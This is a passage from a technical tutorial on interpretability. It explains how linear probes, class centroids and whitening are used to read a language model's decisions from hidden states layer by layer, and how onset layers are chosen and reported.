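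The design of transformers may also help explain why linear probes work. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) note in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that attention moves information between positions by matrix multiplication, and that the model computes its final token scores the same way. Whatever passes through these steps has to be in a form that a linear map can decode. Stated as a theorem, this argument nearly assumes its conclusion, because it covers only features that a linear map can already decode. It also leaves out the model's MLPs, which can respond to combinations that no weighted sum captures.

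Their experiment is more informative. They trained a small transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, but replaced the usual linear output step with an MLP. The model was right about 95 percent of the time, while a linear probe on the same hidden states was right about 20 percent of the time. In other training runs, the linear probe also succeeded. So a linear probe can mostly fail to find an answer that the model holds and uses, at least when the part of the model that reads the answer is nonlinear. A probe could similarly miss a decision that a middle layer passes on to later MLPs.

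The linear representation hypothesis is the broader idea that networks represent features as directions. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version, which covers all features, from a weak one, which covers some. The strong version looks false, because studies they review found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and the numbers in two-digit additions along a spiral. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, because its defenders can treat any nonlinear feature as an exception. Lee and colleagues propose stating each claim for a single model, layer, feature and dataset, and separating the claim that a feature is linearly readable from the claim that the model uses it. They add that the mathematical arguments for linearity apply only to the last layer, whereas experiments tend to find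 the clearest linear readouts in the middle layers, and nobody has a settled explanation for this difference.

Linear probes can still work on some of the counterexamples. If the seven days lie on a circle, a straight line can separate any one of them from the other six, so a seven-way linear probe could identify the day perfectly even though no single direction encodes it. Zhang and McCoy (2026) make a related point about order in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*. A plain sum of concept vectors can't distinguish the sequence 2, 1, 7 from 2, 7, 1. They instead model the hidden state as a sum of items, each bound to a position or grammatical role, and show that reading out one role is still a linear operation. They built probes from this model without training them as classifiers, and these did about as well as ordinary probes.

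A linear probe is a reasonable first choice for a decision with two outcomes, but the literature doesn't guarantee that it will work at a given layer. When it fails, the problem may be with the label.

### Black and white, mine and yours

The best-known example comes from the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs, and a move flips any opposing discs it traps in a line, so a disc can change colour many times. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model received only a list of the squares played, in order. It learned to predict legal moves with an error rate of 0.01 percent.

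They then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got more than 20 percent of squares wrong at every layer, compared with about 27 percent for the best layer of an untrained network. Nonlinear probes reduced the error to 1.7 percent. These results suggested that the model represented the board in a nonlinear form.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used the same model but trained their probes to predict whether a disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than whether it was black or white. The table shows the percentage of squares each probe got right at four of the eight points where they recorded hidden states.

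| Probe and label | 1st | 2nd | 5th | 7th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty | 62.2 | 74.8 | 75.0 | 74.8 |
| Nonlinear, black/white/empty | 63.4 | 88.6 | 97.5 | 98.7 |
| Linear, mine/yours/empty | 90.9 | 94.8 | 99.0 | 99.6 |

The mine/yours and black/white labels contain the same information for anyone who knows whose turn it is, but they differ greatly for a linear probe. If mine is +1 and yours is −1, and black to move is +1 and white to move is −1, then a disc is black when the product of the two numbers is +1. A linear probe can't compute this product from a weighted sum of the two numbers. A linear probe that treats "mine" as "black" is right when black is to move and wrong when white is. Because the turns alternate, it is right only about half the time. A nonlinear probe can compute the product.

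The error rate of the linear black/white probes fits this account. About 53 percent of squares in Li and colleagues' data were empty. A probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of the others at random would score 0.53 + 0.47/2, or about 76 percent, close to what the linear probes achieved.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, repeated the measurement, choosing the layer on one set of games and scoring it on another. Linear probes scored 74.5 percent with black and white labels and 98.6 percent with mine and yours labels. Garg also trained a classifier without hidden states. Its inputs were only when each square was played and by whom, and it ignored all flips. It scored 80 percent with black and white labels, so the linear probe's 74.5 percent was no evidence that the model tracked the colours.

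*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that the relative label also suits the task better, because whether a move is legal depends on whose discs are where, not on their colours. *MetaOthello* (2026) found that linear probes for mine and yours also work in models trained on variants of the game. When Nanda and colleagues pushed hidden states along their probes' directions to change the owner of a disc, the model's predicted moves mostly matched the altered board, averaging 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 without the push.

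The same problem can occur with a model's decisions. Suppose every prompt offers two options, A and B, one of which is to use a calculator, and the researcher swaps the letters in half the prompts to avoid a bias towards A. Whether the model picks the calculator then depends on both the letter it picks and the order of the options. If the hidden state encodes the letter and the order separately, a linear probe for the letter will succeed and a linear probe for the calculator will perform at chance, although the state fully determines both. Before concluding that a decision isn't readable at some layer, a researcher should fit a separate probe for each order of the options, probe for the other label, or check whether a small nonlinear probe succeeds.

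## Computing a centroid for each outcome at every layer

Training a linear probe means searching for weights that lower a loss. Centroids need no search, only averages.

### Averages as a classifier

At a given layer and position, the centroid of outcome a is

c_a = (1/n_a) Σ hᵢ

where the sum runs over the n_a training examples in which the model gave answer a. The nearest-centroid rule predicts the outcome for which the distance ‖h − c_a‖ is smallest. The researcher computes new centroids at each layer, since one from layer 10 would be in the wrong place at layer 20.

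With two outcomes, A and B, this rule is itself a linear probe. If we write out the two squared distances and cancel what they share, the rule becomes: predict A when

(c_A − c_B)·h > (‖c_A‖² − ‖c_B‖²) / 2

The left side is a weighted sum of the hidden state's components, with the difference-in-means direction as the weights. With more than two outcomes, each outcome a gets the score c_a·h − ‖c_a‖²/2, and the prediction is the outcome with the highest score. This has the same form as a softmax probe.

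The threshold lies halfway between the centroids, which suits outcomes that are equally common and equally spread out. If only a tenth of requests end in a tool call, for example, a threshold set on validation data is better.

Minimal pairs work particularly well with averages. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* points out that the difference between two averages equals the average of the differences within pairs, so anything both members of a pair share cancels out.

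The nearest-centroid rule still needs to be tested on held-out examples. Suppose five requests ended in A and five in B, and the hidden states have thousands of independent components that contain nothing about the outcome. If the rule is tested on the same ten requests, each request contributes a fifth of its own centroid. Its squared distance to that centroid is therefore about 0.8 times the total variance, compared with 1.2 times for the other centroid, so the rule classifies all ten correctly.

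### Why a few large dimensions spoil raw distances

In a transformer's hidden states, a few components often vary far more than the rest. Suppose a hidden state has 4,096 components, one with a standard deviation of 100 and the others with a standard deviation of 1. The large component then accounts for about 71 percent of the average squared distance between two random states.

The large component can add a lot of noise to the weighted sum even if it has nothing to do with the outcome. With unlimited data, the two centroids would agree on that component, but with 50 examples per outcome they will typically differ there by about 20 through chance alone (100 × √(2/50)). Multiplying that difference by the component's own variation of 100 adds noise of around 2,000 to the weighted sum. If the outcome shifts 20 other components by 1 each, the real gap between the two groups is only 20.

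Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, measured how much such components dominate cosine similarity in four older language models. In two late layers of XLNet, a single component out of 768 accounted for about 99 percent of the average similarity between random tokens. When they removed one component from layer 11 of BERT, the new similarities explained only 5 percent of the variation in the old ones. They reached similar conclusions for straight-line distance. Standardising each component largely solved the problem and brought word similarities closer to human judgments.

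Newer models also have at least two kinds of large components. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) describes values that are often thousands of times the median but occur only at particular tokens. In LLaMA2-13B, they occur in two fixed components, and only at the first token of the text. Recording activations at the last prompt token mostly avoids them. In *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, Vemula (2026) gave small transformers a separate protected channel for the final answer to test whether this would remove the need for such values. The values reappeared inside the new channel.

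Other large components are harder to avoid. In *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) looked for components of the last layer that take extreme values on at least half of all inputs. They found 12 in Llama-3-8B and 38 in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Setting the 12 in Llama to zero lowered its accuracy at predicting the next word from 49.2 to 41.8 percent, apparently because these components favour common words. Rescaling large components before computing distances is therefore safer than deleting them, which could throw away something the model uses.

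### Whitening

Standardising gives every component the same variance but leaves the correlations between components in place. Whitening removes those as well. It starts from the covariance matrix Σ, which lists how much each component varies and how each pair varies together. The eigenvectors of Σ are perpendicular directions u₁, u₂, … along which the hidden states vary without correlation. Whitening measures the state along each of these directions and divides by the standard deviation sⱼ there:

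yⱼ = uⱼ·(h − μ) / sⱼ

Here μ is the average state. As *Training-Free Policy Violation Detection via Activation-Space Whitening in LLMs* (2025) shows, straight-line distance in the new coordinates equals what statisticians call the Mahalanobis distance in the old ones:

‖y − y′‖² = (h − h′)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − h′)

A gap of 3 therefore counts much more along a direction where states usually vary by 1 than along one where they usually vary by 30.

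If two outcomes A and B have centroids c_A and c_B, the nearest-centroid rule after whitening with a covariance matrix Σ has the weights Σ⁻¹(c_A − c_B). If Σ is the covariance within each outcome, this is linear discriminant analysis, which Ronald Fisher published in 1936. No classifier does better when both outcomes are equally common and follow normal distributions with the same covariance. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) proves that logistic regression finds the same direction if the outcomes share a covariance and the data are unlimited.

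Real data are limited, and that makes Σ hard to invert. With 1,000 examples of 4,096 components, there are at least 3,098 directions in which the training examples of each outcome don't vary at all. Their estimated variance is zero, so the formula would divide by zero. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, handle this by adding a constant λ to the variance in every direction, which gives the weights

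w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (c_A − c_B)

With a very large λ, the weights point along the plain difference in means, and as λ shrinks the correction for covariance becomes stronger.

Sadeghi and Becker tried 13 values of λ in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, using one middle layer of each. One label was whether an answer to a trivia question was true, and the other was whether a review was positive. With λ equal to the average variance per component, the held-out AUROC was 0.96 to 0.98 across all six combinations of model and label, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the plain difference in means. Researchers have to set λ relative to the model's variance, because the average variance was about 0.01 in Llama and 4,000 to 7,000 in Gemma.

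Another solution is to keep only the k directions with the most variance and whiten those. This is simple, but it discards any low-variance direction, even one that distinguishes the outcomes.

Researchers also have to choose whether to whiten with the covariance within outcomes or the covariance of all the states together. Both give the same predictions if there are only two outcomes and no directions are dropped. With more outcomes, the predictions can differ because the overall covariance includes the spread of the centroids, so whitening with it shrinks the directions along which the centroids lie furthest apart.

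### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose hidden states have only two components, and the centroid is (1, 0) for tool calls and (−1, 0) for direct answers. Within each outcome, both components are normally distributed with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The two outcomes are equally common.

The difference-in-means direction is (1, 0) − (−1, 0) = (2, 0), so the plain nearest-centroid rule depends only on whether the first component is positive. For tool calls, that component has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, so the rule classifies about 84 percent of them correctly.

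The whitened rule does much better. The covariance matrix within each outcome has 1 on the diagonal and 0.9 elsewhere, and its inverse is

Σ⁻¹ = (1/0.19) × [1, −0.9; −0.9, 1]

where the semicolon separates the two rows. Multiplying this by (2, 0) gives weights of (10.5, −9.5). The accuracy depends on the Mahalanobis distance between the centroids, which is √(2 × 10.5), or about 4.6 standard deviations. Half of that is 2.3, and a normal variable stays within 2.3 standard deviations on one side about 99 percent of the time.

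The second component gets nearly as much weight as the first, yet its average is 0 for both outcomes, so on its own it would predict the outcome no better than chance. It helps because it can be used to estimate the noise in the first component. For a new state at (0.5, 1.5), the first component is positive, so the plain rule predicts a tool call. But a second component of 1.5 means that the first is probably about 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35 higher than usual for its outcome. Without that excess it would be −0.85, which suggests a direct answer. The weighted sum, 10.5 × 0.5 − 9.5 × 1.5 = −9, is also negative.

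Dropping directions can reduce accuracy. In the same example, if we keep only the direction in which all the states together vary most, roughly (0.86, 0.51), accuracy falls to about 74 percent, below that of the plain rule.

### Why probe weights are not a picture of the signal

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, described this problem for brain recordings. In their simplest example, one sensor picks up a brain signal plus a strong heartbeat, and a second sensor picks up only the heartbeat. The best way to recover the signal is to subtract the second sensor from the first, so the weights are 1 and −1. Someone who assumed that large weights mark where the signal is would wrongly conclude that both sensors pick it up. Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who relied on a map of these weights could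 cut in the wrong place.

They call the weights a filter and the way the signal actually shows up in the measurements a pattern. A filter has to pick up the signal and cancel the noise at the same time, and its weights mix the two jobs. For a single linear probe, they show how to convert one into the other:

pattern ∝ Σ_h w

Here Σ_h is the covariance of all the hidden states together, so each entry of the pattern is the covariance between one component and the probe's output. In the two-dimensional example, Σ_h has 2 and 1 on the diagonal and 0.9 elsewhere. Multiplying it by (10.5, −9.5) gives about (12.5, 0), which correctly shows that only the first component differs between the outcomes. This is the difference-in-means direction again, and Sadeghi and Becker show that the pattern points in that direction for linear discriminant analysis in general.

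To find which components of a hidden state differ between two outcomes, a researcher should therefore compare the centroids rather than inspect the probe's weights. Converting the weights into a pattern doesn't correct a probe that has learned the wrong distinction. If the probe has learned to detect arithmetic questions instead of tool calls, the pattern will accurately describe arithmetic questions, not tool calls.

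The angle between two probes' weight vectors, which Cheng and colleagues used to compare need with action, is unreliable for a similar reason. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) studied probes for several kinds of truthfulness on hidden states with 8,192 components, whose variation was concentrated in fewer than 100 effective dimensions. The ordinary cosine between two probes explained 56 percent of the variation in how well a probe trained on one kind worked on another. A cosine weighted by the hidden states' covariance, which discounts directions in which they hardly vary, explained 98 percent.

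### Sixty-two answers in four models

*The Shape of Wisdom* (Rana, 2026) is the fullest study of centroids layer by layer. It covers 2,256 factual questions with 62 possible answers (24 countries, 16 cities, 12 languages and 10 sports), so many questions share an answer. "Argentina", for example, can be the country of a person, a town or a film. Rana gave the questions, in up to three wordings each, to Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.2-1B, and recorded the hidden state at the last prompt token after every layer, before the model's final normalisation.

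Rana grouped the questions by the answer the model gave, whether or not it was correct. If a model wrongly answered "Chile" to a question about an Argentine, that question counted towards Chile's centroid. Rana built the centroids from questions about half of the subjects and tested them on questions about the other half, so no person appeared in both sets. An answer needed at least five training questions about at least three subjects to get a centroid.

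For each test question, Rana found the nearest centroid among answers of the same kind. Readability is the share of questions for which that centroid's answer matched the model's. Chance is about 4 percent for countries and 10 percent for sports. Before measuring distances, Rana whitened the states using the 128 directions with the most overall variance at that layer, and moved each variance a tenth of the way towards the average so that whitening wouldn't magnify the low-variance directions too much.

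In every model, readability jumped at a single layer.

| Model | Layers | Layer of the jump | Depth | Readability one layer earlier | At the jump | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 15 | 47% | 32% | 71% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 20 | 71% | 28% | 67% | 92% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | 26 | 62% | 35% | 83% | 92% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | 10 | 62% | 35% | 74% | 86% |

The jump occurs at quite different depths in the two Llama models, so a researcher can't reuse one model's layer for another, even within the same family.

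Rana used two baselines. The first gave each question the answer to a different, randomly chosen fact of the same kind, and readability fell to between 6 and 8 percent. The second replaced the hidden state with a vector based on the question's spelling, to test how well spelling alone, such as that of a Japanese-sounding name, predicts the answer. Its readability was 11 to 18 percent. Readability before the jump was already higher than both baselines, at 20 to 55 percent, but did not grow as the jump approached. Rana suggests that the models may encode some information about a name before they retrieve the fact, which the spelling baseline wouldn't capture.

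### Is the jump real?

The whitening could exaggerate how sudden the change is. A direction that carries the answer might have too little variance to be among the top 128 at layer 14, and just enough at layer 15. Readability would then jump even if that variance had grown only slightly.

Rana's second measure, tightness, avoids this because it uses the raw hidden states:

T = D_between / D_within

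D_between is the average squared distance of the centroids from their common centre, and D_within is the average squared distance of the test questions from the centroid of their own answer. A high ratio of D_between to D_within means that questions with the same answer lie close together relative to the distance between the answers' centroids. Unlike the cut-off at 128 directions, large components can distort this ratio.

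Tightness rose 16- to 25-fold from its lowest to its highest value. On a logarithmic scale, the steps into and out of the jump layer together made up 16 to 32 percent of that rise, compared with 5 to 13 percent if every layer had contributed equally. The change is therefore concentrated around the jump layer, but tightness kept rising for about ten more layers, so the hidden states take much longer to finish gathering than the readability curve alone suggests.

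### What do the centroids follow?

Questions with the same answer may also share a topic, wording or output word, and any of these could make their hidden states similar. Rana tested each possibility by changing how the centroids were built or what the states contained. The table gives readability at 90 percent of each model's depth.

| Model | Standard | Other relations | Other wordings | Answer words removed | True-answer centroids |
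|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94% | 91% | 94% | 94% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 90% | 85% | 90% | 90% | 65% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 92% | 90% | 92% | 91% | 73% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 86% | 76% | 85% | 85% | 61% |

For "other relations", Rana built the centroids from one type of question, such as a person's citizenship, and tested them on other types, such as the country of a town. Readability dropped by only a few points in the three larger models, so topic probably doesn't explain the result. Centroids from plainly worded questions worked just as well on rewordings, including some written like casual messages.

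The output word is a more serious concern, because a model scores each possible next token by comparing the final hidden state with a vector for that token. Rana removed the component of every hidden state along these vectors for all tokens in the 62 answer names, then rebuilt the centroids, and readability barely changed.

This rules out the simplest version of the worry, that the centroid for Argentina is just the output vector for "Argentina". It doesn't show that the centroid represents the country rather than a plan to say its name. Rana notes that a plan formed in the middle of the network doesn't have to lie along the output vectors, and that these tests can't distinguish it from the answer itself. Predicting what the model will say doesn't require that distinction.

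For the last column of the table, Rana grouped the training questions by their true answer and measured how often the nearest centroid matched a test question's true answer. These scores are lower, as we would expect if the hidden states mainly follow the answer the model gives. But a readout that recovered the model's answer perfectly would match the true answer only as often as the model is right, which was 63, 58, 67 and 48 percent of the time on the plainly worded questions, in the order of the table. The true-answer centroids scored 6 to 13 points above these accuracies. This suggests that the states contain some information about the right answer even when the model gives a wrong one, though the comparison is rough because the accuracies leave out the rewordings.

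A comparison between models holds the question itself fixed. When two models gave different answers to the same question, each model's hidden state at the jump was closer to its own centroid for its own answer than to its own centroid for the other model's answer in 66 to 88 percent of cases. Guessing would give 50 percent. (Rana also moved hidden states from one centroid to another, which tests whether the models use this information.)

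### Wrong answers that were nearly right

Rana examined the wrong answers further by repeating the questions in multiple-choice form. A wrong answer counted as a near miss if the model then picked the right answer in at least three of four orderings of the options. Near misses made up 52 to 60 percent of wrong answers in the three larger models, but only 6 percent in Llama-3.2-1B.

At the layer of the jump, Rana ranked the centroids by their distance from the hidden state. The right answer's centroid had a median rank of 1 or 2 for near misses and 4 to 8 for other wrong answers. This rank separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.82. Ranking the candidate answers by the model's output probabilities did about equally well, at 0.77 to 0.82. The model's confidence in its reply reached only 0.49 to 0.66.

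The comparison with confidence is a little unfair, because both rankings require knowing the right answer and confidence doesn't, so nobody could use the centroid rank to catch unknown errors. But the result does show that the right answer was already a close runner-up at the layer where answers first became readable, often more than a third of the network before the output.

Sports were an exception to much of this. Their readability rose by only 7 to 19 points at the jump, compared with 41 to 52 points for countries, cities and languages. Late in the network it was 63 to 90 percent, compared with 89 to 94 percent for the other three. Sports are the only answers in the study that aren't names. They also have the fewest candidates and only one type of question, so Rana can't tell which difference matters. All four models are small by current standards, with 1 to 9 billion parameters, and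 every question has a short answer from a fixed list. Results for a choice such as whether to call a tool may resemble those for sports more than those for countries, or may resemble neither.

### When centroids are the better choice

Centroids are most attractive when there are many outcomes and few examples of each. A softmax probe for 62 answers on states with 4,096 components would have 254,014 weights and constants to fit jointly. The centroids contain nearly as many numbers, but each centroid is the average of the states from one answer's examples. Adding a sixty-third answer requires one more average and leaves the others unchanged.

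Centroids also make layers easier to compare, because computing them doesn't require an optimiser, which might work better at one layer than at another. Whitening brings back some choices, such as λ or the number of directions, which a researcher should fix in advance or set on validation data.

When individual examples are very noisy, there may be little to learn beyond the averages. In *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs*, Tahmassebpur, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on images with most pixels replaced by random values. They found that with about 90 percent of pixels replaced, the networks classified clean images about as well as the nearest-centroid rule, and they derived this rule mathematically for very wide networks and heavy noise. However, their noise was independent from pixel to pixel, whereas the variation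 in hidden states is strongly correlated, which is why whitening matters so much for hidden states.

Plain averages can also generalize better than logistic regression when the test examples differ from the training examples. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trained both kinds of probe on textbook prose, then tested them on medical questions in several styles. They did about equally well on most styles. On terse clinical notes, the style furthest from a textbook, the difference in means had the higher AUROC in all four models, by 0.07 on average.

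The two-dimensional example suggests a reason. The weights (10.5, −9.5) rely on a correlation of 0.9 between the components. If the correlation is −0.9 in a new set of examples, those weights classify about 71 percent correctly, while the difference in means still classifies 84 percent correctly. By the same logic, Marks and Tegmark correct for covariance only when the test statements come from the same dataset as the training statements.

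### When centroids fail

A centroid is a poor summary of an outcome whose hidden states form several clusters. Suppose half of a model's tool calls are web searches, with hidden states around (3, 0), and half are calculations, with hidden states around (−3, 0). If direct answers lie around (0, 0), the centroids for tool calls and direct answers coincide, so the nearest-centroid rule can't distinguish the two outcomes. A linear probe can't separate them either. One remedy is to compute separate centroids for searches, calculations and direct answers, find the nearest one, and count both searches and calculations as "tool".

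Marks and Tegmark found a milder version of this in real hidden states. They plotted true and false statements along the main directions of variation in LLaMA-2-13B. The order of true and false was reversed between statements of the form "x is larger than y" and those of the form "x is smaller than y". Pooling the two kinds of statement largely cancels these differences.

Pooling is sometimes useful. Probes trained on the pooled comparison statements, including the difference in means, were over 95 percent accurate on statements about Spanish words. Pooling had apparently cancelled a feature specific to the comparisons and left one that tracks truth more generally.

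The same cancellation can mislead a researcher trying to locate a decision. In early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, true and false statements about cities also separated in the opposite direction from their negations. In later layers the two directions were at right angles, and later still they lined up. Centroids for the pooled statements could therefore make true and false seem easier to tell apart in later layers, even if they were equally easy to tell apart within each group at every layer. A researcher who sees a jump in a late layer should check whether separate centroids for each type of request show it at the same layer.

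Curved arrangements, such as the circle of weekdays, cause a related problem. If a model calls a calendar tool for requests about any day, the hidden states for those calls might form a ring around the direct answers. The centroid of the tool calls would then fall at the ring's centre, among the direct answers and away from every tool call. Using a separate centroid for each day would solve this, but only if the researcher already suspects that the day matters. Otherwise, a small nonlinear probe is a more practical check.

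Uneven numbers of examples are a less visible source of error. A centroid averaged over n examples carries some of their noise, which adds as much as k/n to squared distances in k whitened dimensions. With 128 dimensions, this is about 26 for an outcome with five examples and about 1 for an outcome with a hundred. Hidden states will tend to appear too far from the rare outcome's centroid, so the rule will predict that outcome too seldom. Using the same number of training examples for every outcome removes this bias but makes the centroids for the common outcomes noisier.

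## Reading the results across layers

Probes and centroids both produce a held-out score for each layer. To turn these scores into a claim such as "the model decides at layer 13", a researcher needs a rule for picking the layer, and different rules can pick quite different layers.

### One curve, three onsets

Suppose a model chooses among ten answers, so guessing is right 10 percent of the time. A probe scores about 10 percent up to layer 9. At layers 10 to 15 it scores 20, 28, 48, 72, 86 and 90 percent, and it stays at 90 percent in later layers.

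| Rule | Score needed | Onset layer |
|---|---|---|
| First above chance | more than 10% | 10 |
| Half the rise from chance to peak | 50% | 13 |
| 95 percent of the peak | 85.5% | 14 |

The onset under the "first above chance" rule depends partly on the size of the test set. With 20 test questions, a guessing probe's score has a standard deviation of 6.7 points, so 20 percent at layer 10 could easily be luck, and the onset would then move to layer 11. With 2,000 questions, even 12 percent at layer 8 would count as above chance. The other two rules depend less on the size of the test set, but "95 percent of the peak" usually falls where the curve is nearly flat, so a small error can move the onset a long way.

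A researcher who sees the curve before choosing a rule can report layer 10 to argue that the model decides early, or layer 14 to argue that it decides late. Researchers should fix the rule beforehand and report the onset with an uncertainty interval. If the test set has 200 questions, layer 14 passes the 95 percent rule by one question, and layer 12 misses the halfway mark by four. In a new sample of 200, layer 12 would reach 50 percent roughly three times in ten.

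A researcher can estimate an interval for the onset by drawing 200 questions from the test set with replacement, recomputing the whole curve, applying the rule, and repeating this a thousand times. The interval spans the middle 95 percent of the onsets, which for the halfway rule would be about layer 12 to layer 13. Each draw has to use the same questions at every layer and keep near-duplicates together. To include the uncertainty from training, the researcher also has to redraw the training set and refit the probes.

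Raimondi and Gabbrielli (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing*, defined the onset of a label as the first layer where a probe at the last token reached a fixed threshold of 90 percent accuracy. They used 1,128 exam and student questions labeled by level in Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use to sort questions into six levels, from remembering a fact to creating something new. These labels describe the question rather than a decision by the model, but finding the onset layer is the same problem. The onset was layer 2 of 36 in Qwen3-4B, layer 4 of 32 in both Llama-3.1-8B and a DeepSeek model derived from Llama, and layer 11 of 34 in Gemma-3-4B. They then used layer 5 as a common reference for all four models, although Gemma doesn't reach their threshold until layer 11.

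Chance accuracy was 16.7 percent, but a classifier using only which words each question contained scored 73 percent. Choosing the first layer where a probe beat chance would have picked the model's first layer, mostly because of words like "define" and "design". The 90 percent threshold avoids that problem, but Raimondi and Gabbrielli report that the probes level off at about the same accuracy. With 1,128 questions, the margin of error there is nearly 2 points, so some of the difference between layer 2 and layer 11 may come from the choice of threshold.

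Preprocessing can also change the order in which categories become readable. Bouwens, in *Layer-Wise Category Structure in Large Language Models*, trained 128 probes on four models to recognise 16 kinds of task from 215 prompts. The rank correlation with the original results was 0.287 when he used raw hidden states instead of standardised ones, and 0.101 when he scaled each state to the same length. He reports only whether a category becomes readable early, in the middle or late, which is about as much as 215 prompts can support.

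Some curves have no onset worth reporting. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Gemma-3-27B choose repeatedly between pairs of tasks and estimated from its choices how strongly it favoured each task. They then trained probes to predict the strength of this preference from activations at the end of the task prompt. The correlation between predicted and actual preference was already about 0.6 at layer 2, rose smoothly to 0.825 at layer 32, and then declined slowly. Gilg and colleagues conclude that the preference does not emerge at a distinct layer. In such a case, printing the whole curve is more honest than applying any of the three rules.

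### High scores that later layers inherit

In the invented example, the probe scores 90 percent at layer 15 and at every layer after it. That doesn't mean the later layers do anything with the decision. Each layer adds its update to the residual stream, so for any probe direction w,

w·h₂₀ = w·h₁₅ + w·(the updates from layers 16 to 20)

If those updates add the same amount along w for every request, the requests keep their order, and the AUROC at layer 20 equals the AUROC at layer 15. The plateau then shows only that nothing overwrote the information.

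Raimondi and Gabbrielli conclude from the plateau in their probe scores that the models preserve the Bloom level instead of recomputing it. This may be right, but they trained a new probe at each layer, and those probes would score just as well if every layer wrote the same information in a different direction.

A better test is to train a probe at one layer and apply it unchanged at another. If the layer-15 probe still ranks requests correctly at layer 20, the two layers hold the information along a common direction. AUROC or a correlation suits this test better than accuracy, because the average state shifts between layers and would misplace the old threshold.

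Gilg and colleagues ran this test on every pair of 20 layers in Gemma. A probe from any layer after about layer 26 predicted well at the other layers in that range. Probes from early layers predicted poorly on late states, and vice versa. The weight vectors followed the same pattern, with those from layers 2 to 17 nearly perpendicular to those from layers 29 to 59. There was therefore a change somewhere around layers 17 to 29 that the smooth curve did not show. The early probes may detect the same preference in a different format or something else, such as a topic the model tends to favour.

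Some transfer between neighbouring layers is expected, because each layer's state is the previous layer's state plus an update. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) compared trained models with random-weight versions of the same architectures, and found that much of the similarity it measured between layers comes from the geometry of the residual stream alone. Transfer across ten layers is therefore more informative than transfer across one, but a later layer could still have rewritten the information in the same direction. To check for this, a researcher can project each layer's update onto w and see whether the projection differs between outcomes.

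*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) provides independent evidence that late layers mostly adjust what earlier layers have computed. In Llama 3.1 70B, the size of each layer's update relative to the residual stream dropped sharply around the middle of the network and grew again only in the last few layers. Skipping a layer in the second half for earlier tokens barely changed the computation at later tokens. Most of these measurements used only ten maths problems, though other Llama and Qwen models showed similar patterns.

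The layer with the highest probe score is a poor guess at where a decision forms. Gilg and colleagues found that steering changed Gemma's choices most at layer 23, nine layers before the probe's score peaked.

### Low scores and changed formats

If a probe trained at layer 15 fails at layer 25, the information may still be there in a different direction, in which case a probe trained at layer 25 will find it. If that probe also fails, a small nonlinear probe may succeed, as it did for the dictionary forms that Li and Subramani studied. The information may also have moved to another token, in which case every probe at the original position fails even though the information is still available to the model.

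Scores often fall near the output, where the model uses the hidden state to choose the next token. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) tested the hidden states of several models as text representations in 32 tasks, including classification and clustering. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one, with average gains of 2 to 16 percent. A researcher who probes only the last layer could miss a decision that was easy to read from a middle layer.

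Layers can also remove information. Csordás and colleagues found that many updates in the first half of Llama 3.1 70B point partly against the existing state, which they interpret as erasing information. Anyone claiming that information was lost should therefore list the readouts and positions that failed to recover it.

### Does a growing distance mean a clearer decision?

Some researchers measure the distance between centroids instead of a probe's accuracy, and take a growing distance as a sign that the model is separating the outcomes more clearly.

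In *CLUE*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2025) computed centroids for correct and incorrect solutions to maths problems. For each solution, they subtracted the hidden states at the start of the model's written reasoning from those at the end. They averaged these differences separately over 10,000 correct and 10,000 incorrect solutions to get two centroids per layer. They classified a new solution as correct if the distance from its own difference to the centroids, averaged over all layers, was smaller for the correct centroids than for the incorrect ones.

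This rule correctly classified 80.9 percent of a 1.5-billion-parameter model's solutions to the 2024 AIME, a difficult school math competition. Labeling every solution wrong would have scored 55 percent. For Polaris-4B, the rule scored 81.1 percent, but about 79 percent of that model's solutions were correct, so labeling every solution correct would have done almost as well.

Liang and colleagues then plotted the distance between the two centroids at each layer. The distance rose with depth and usually peaked in the final layers. They concluded that deeper layers hold a more explicit signal of correctness. Raimondi and Gabbrielli found the same pattern for neighbouring Bloom levels. The distances were small in early layers, rose sharply from around layer 5 in Llama, and kept growing to the end. They say the deeper layers actively amplify the distinctions, and they treat the result as confirmation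 that doesn't depend on a probe.

Neither study normalizes the distance between centroids, and hidden states tend to have larger norms in deeper layers. If every state at layer 30 were five times its value at layer 5, the centroids would be five times further apart, but the outcomes would be no easier to tell apart.

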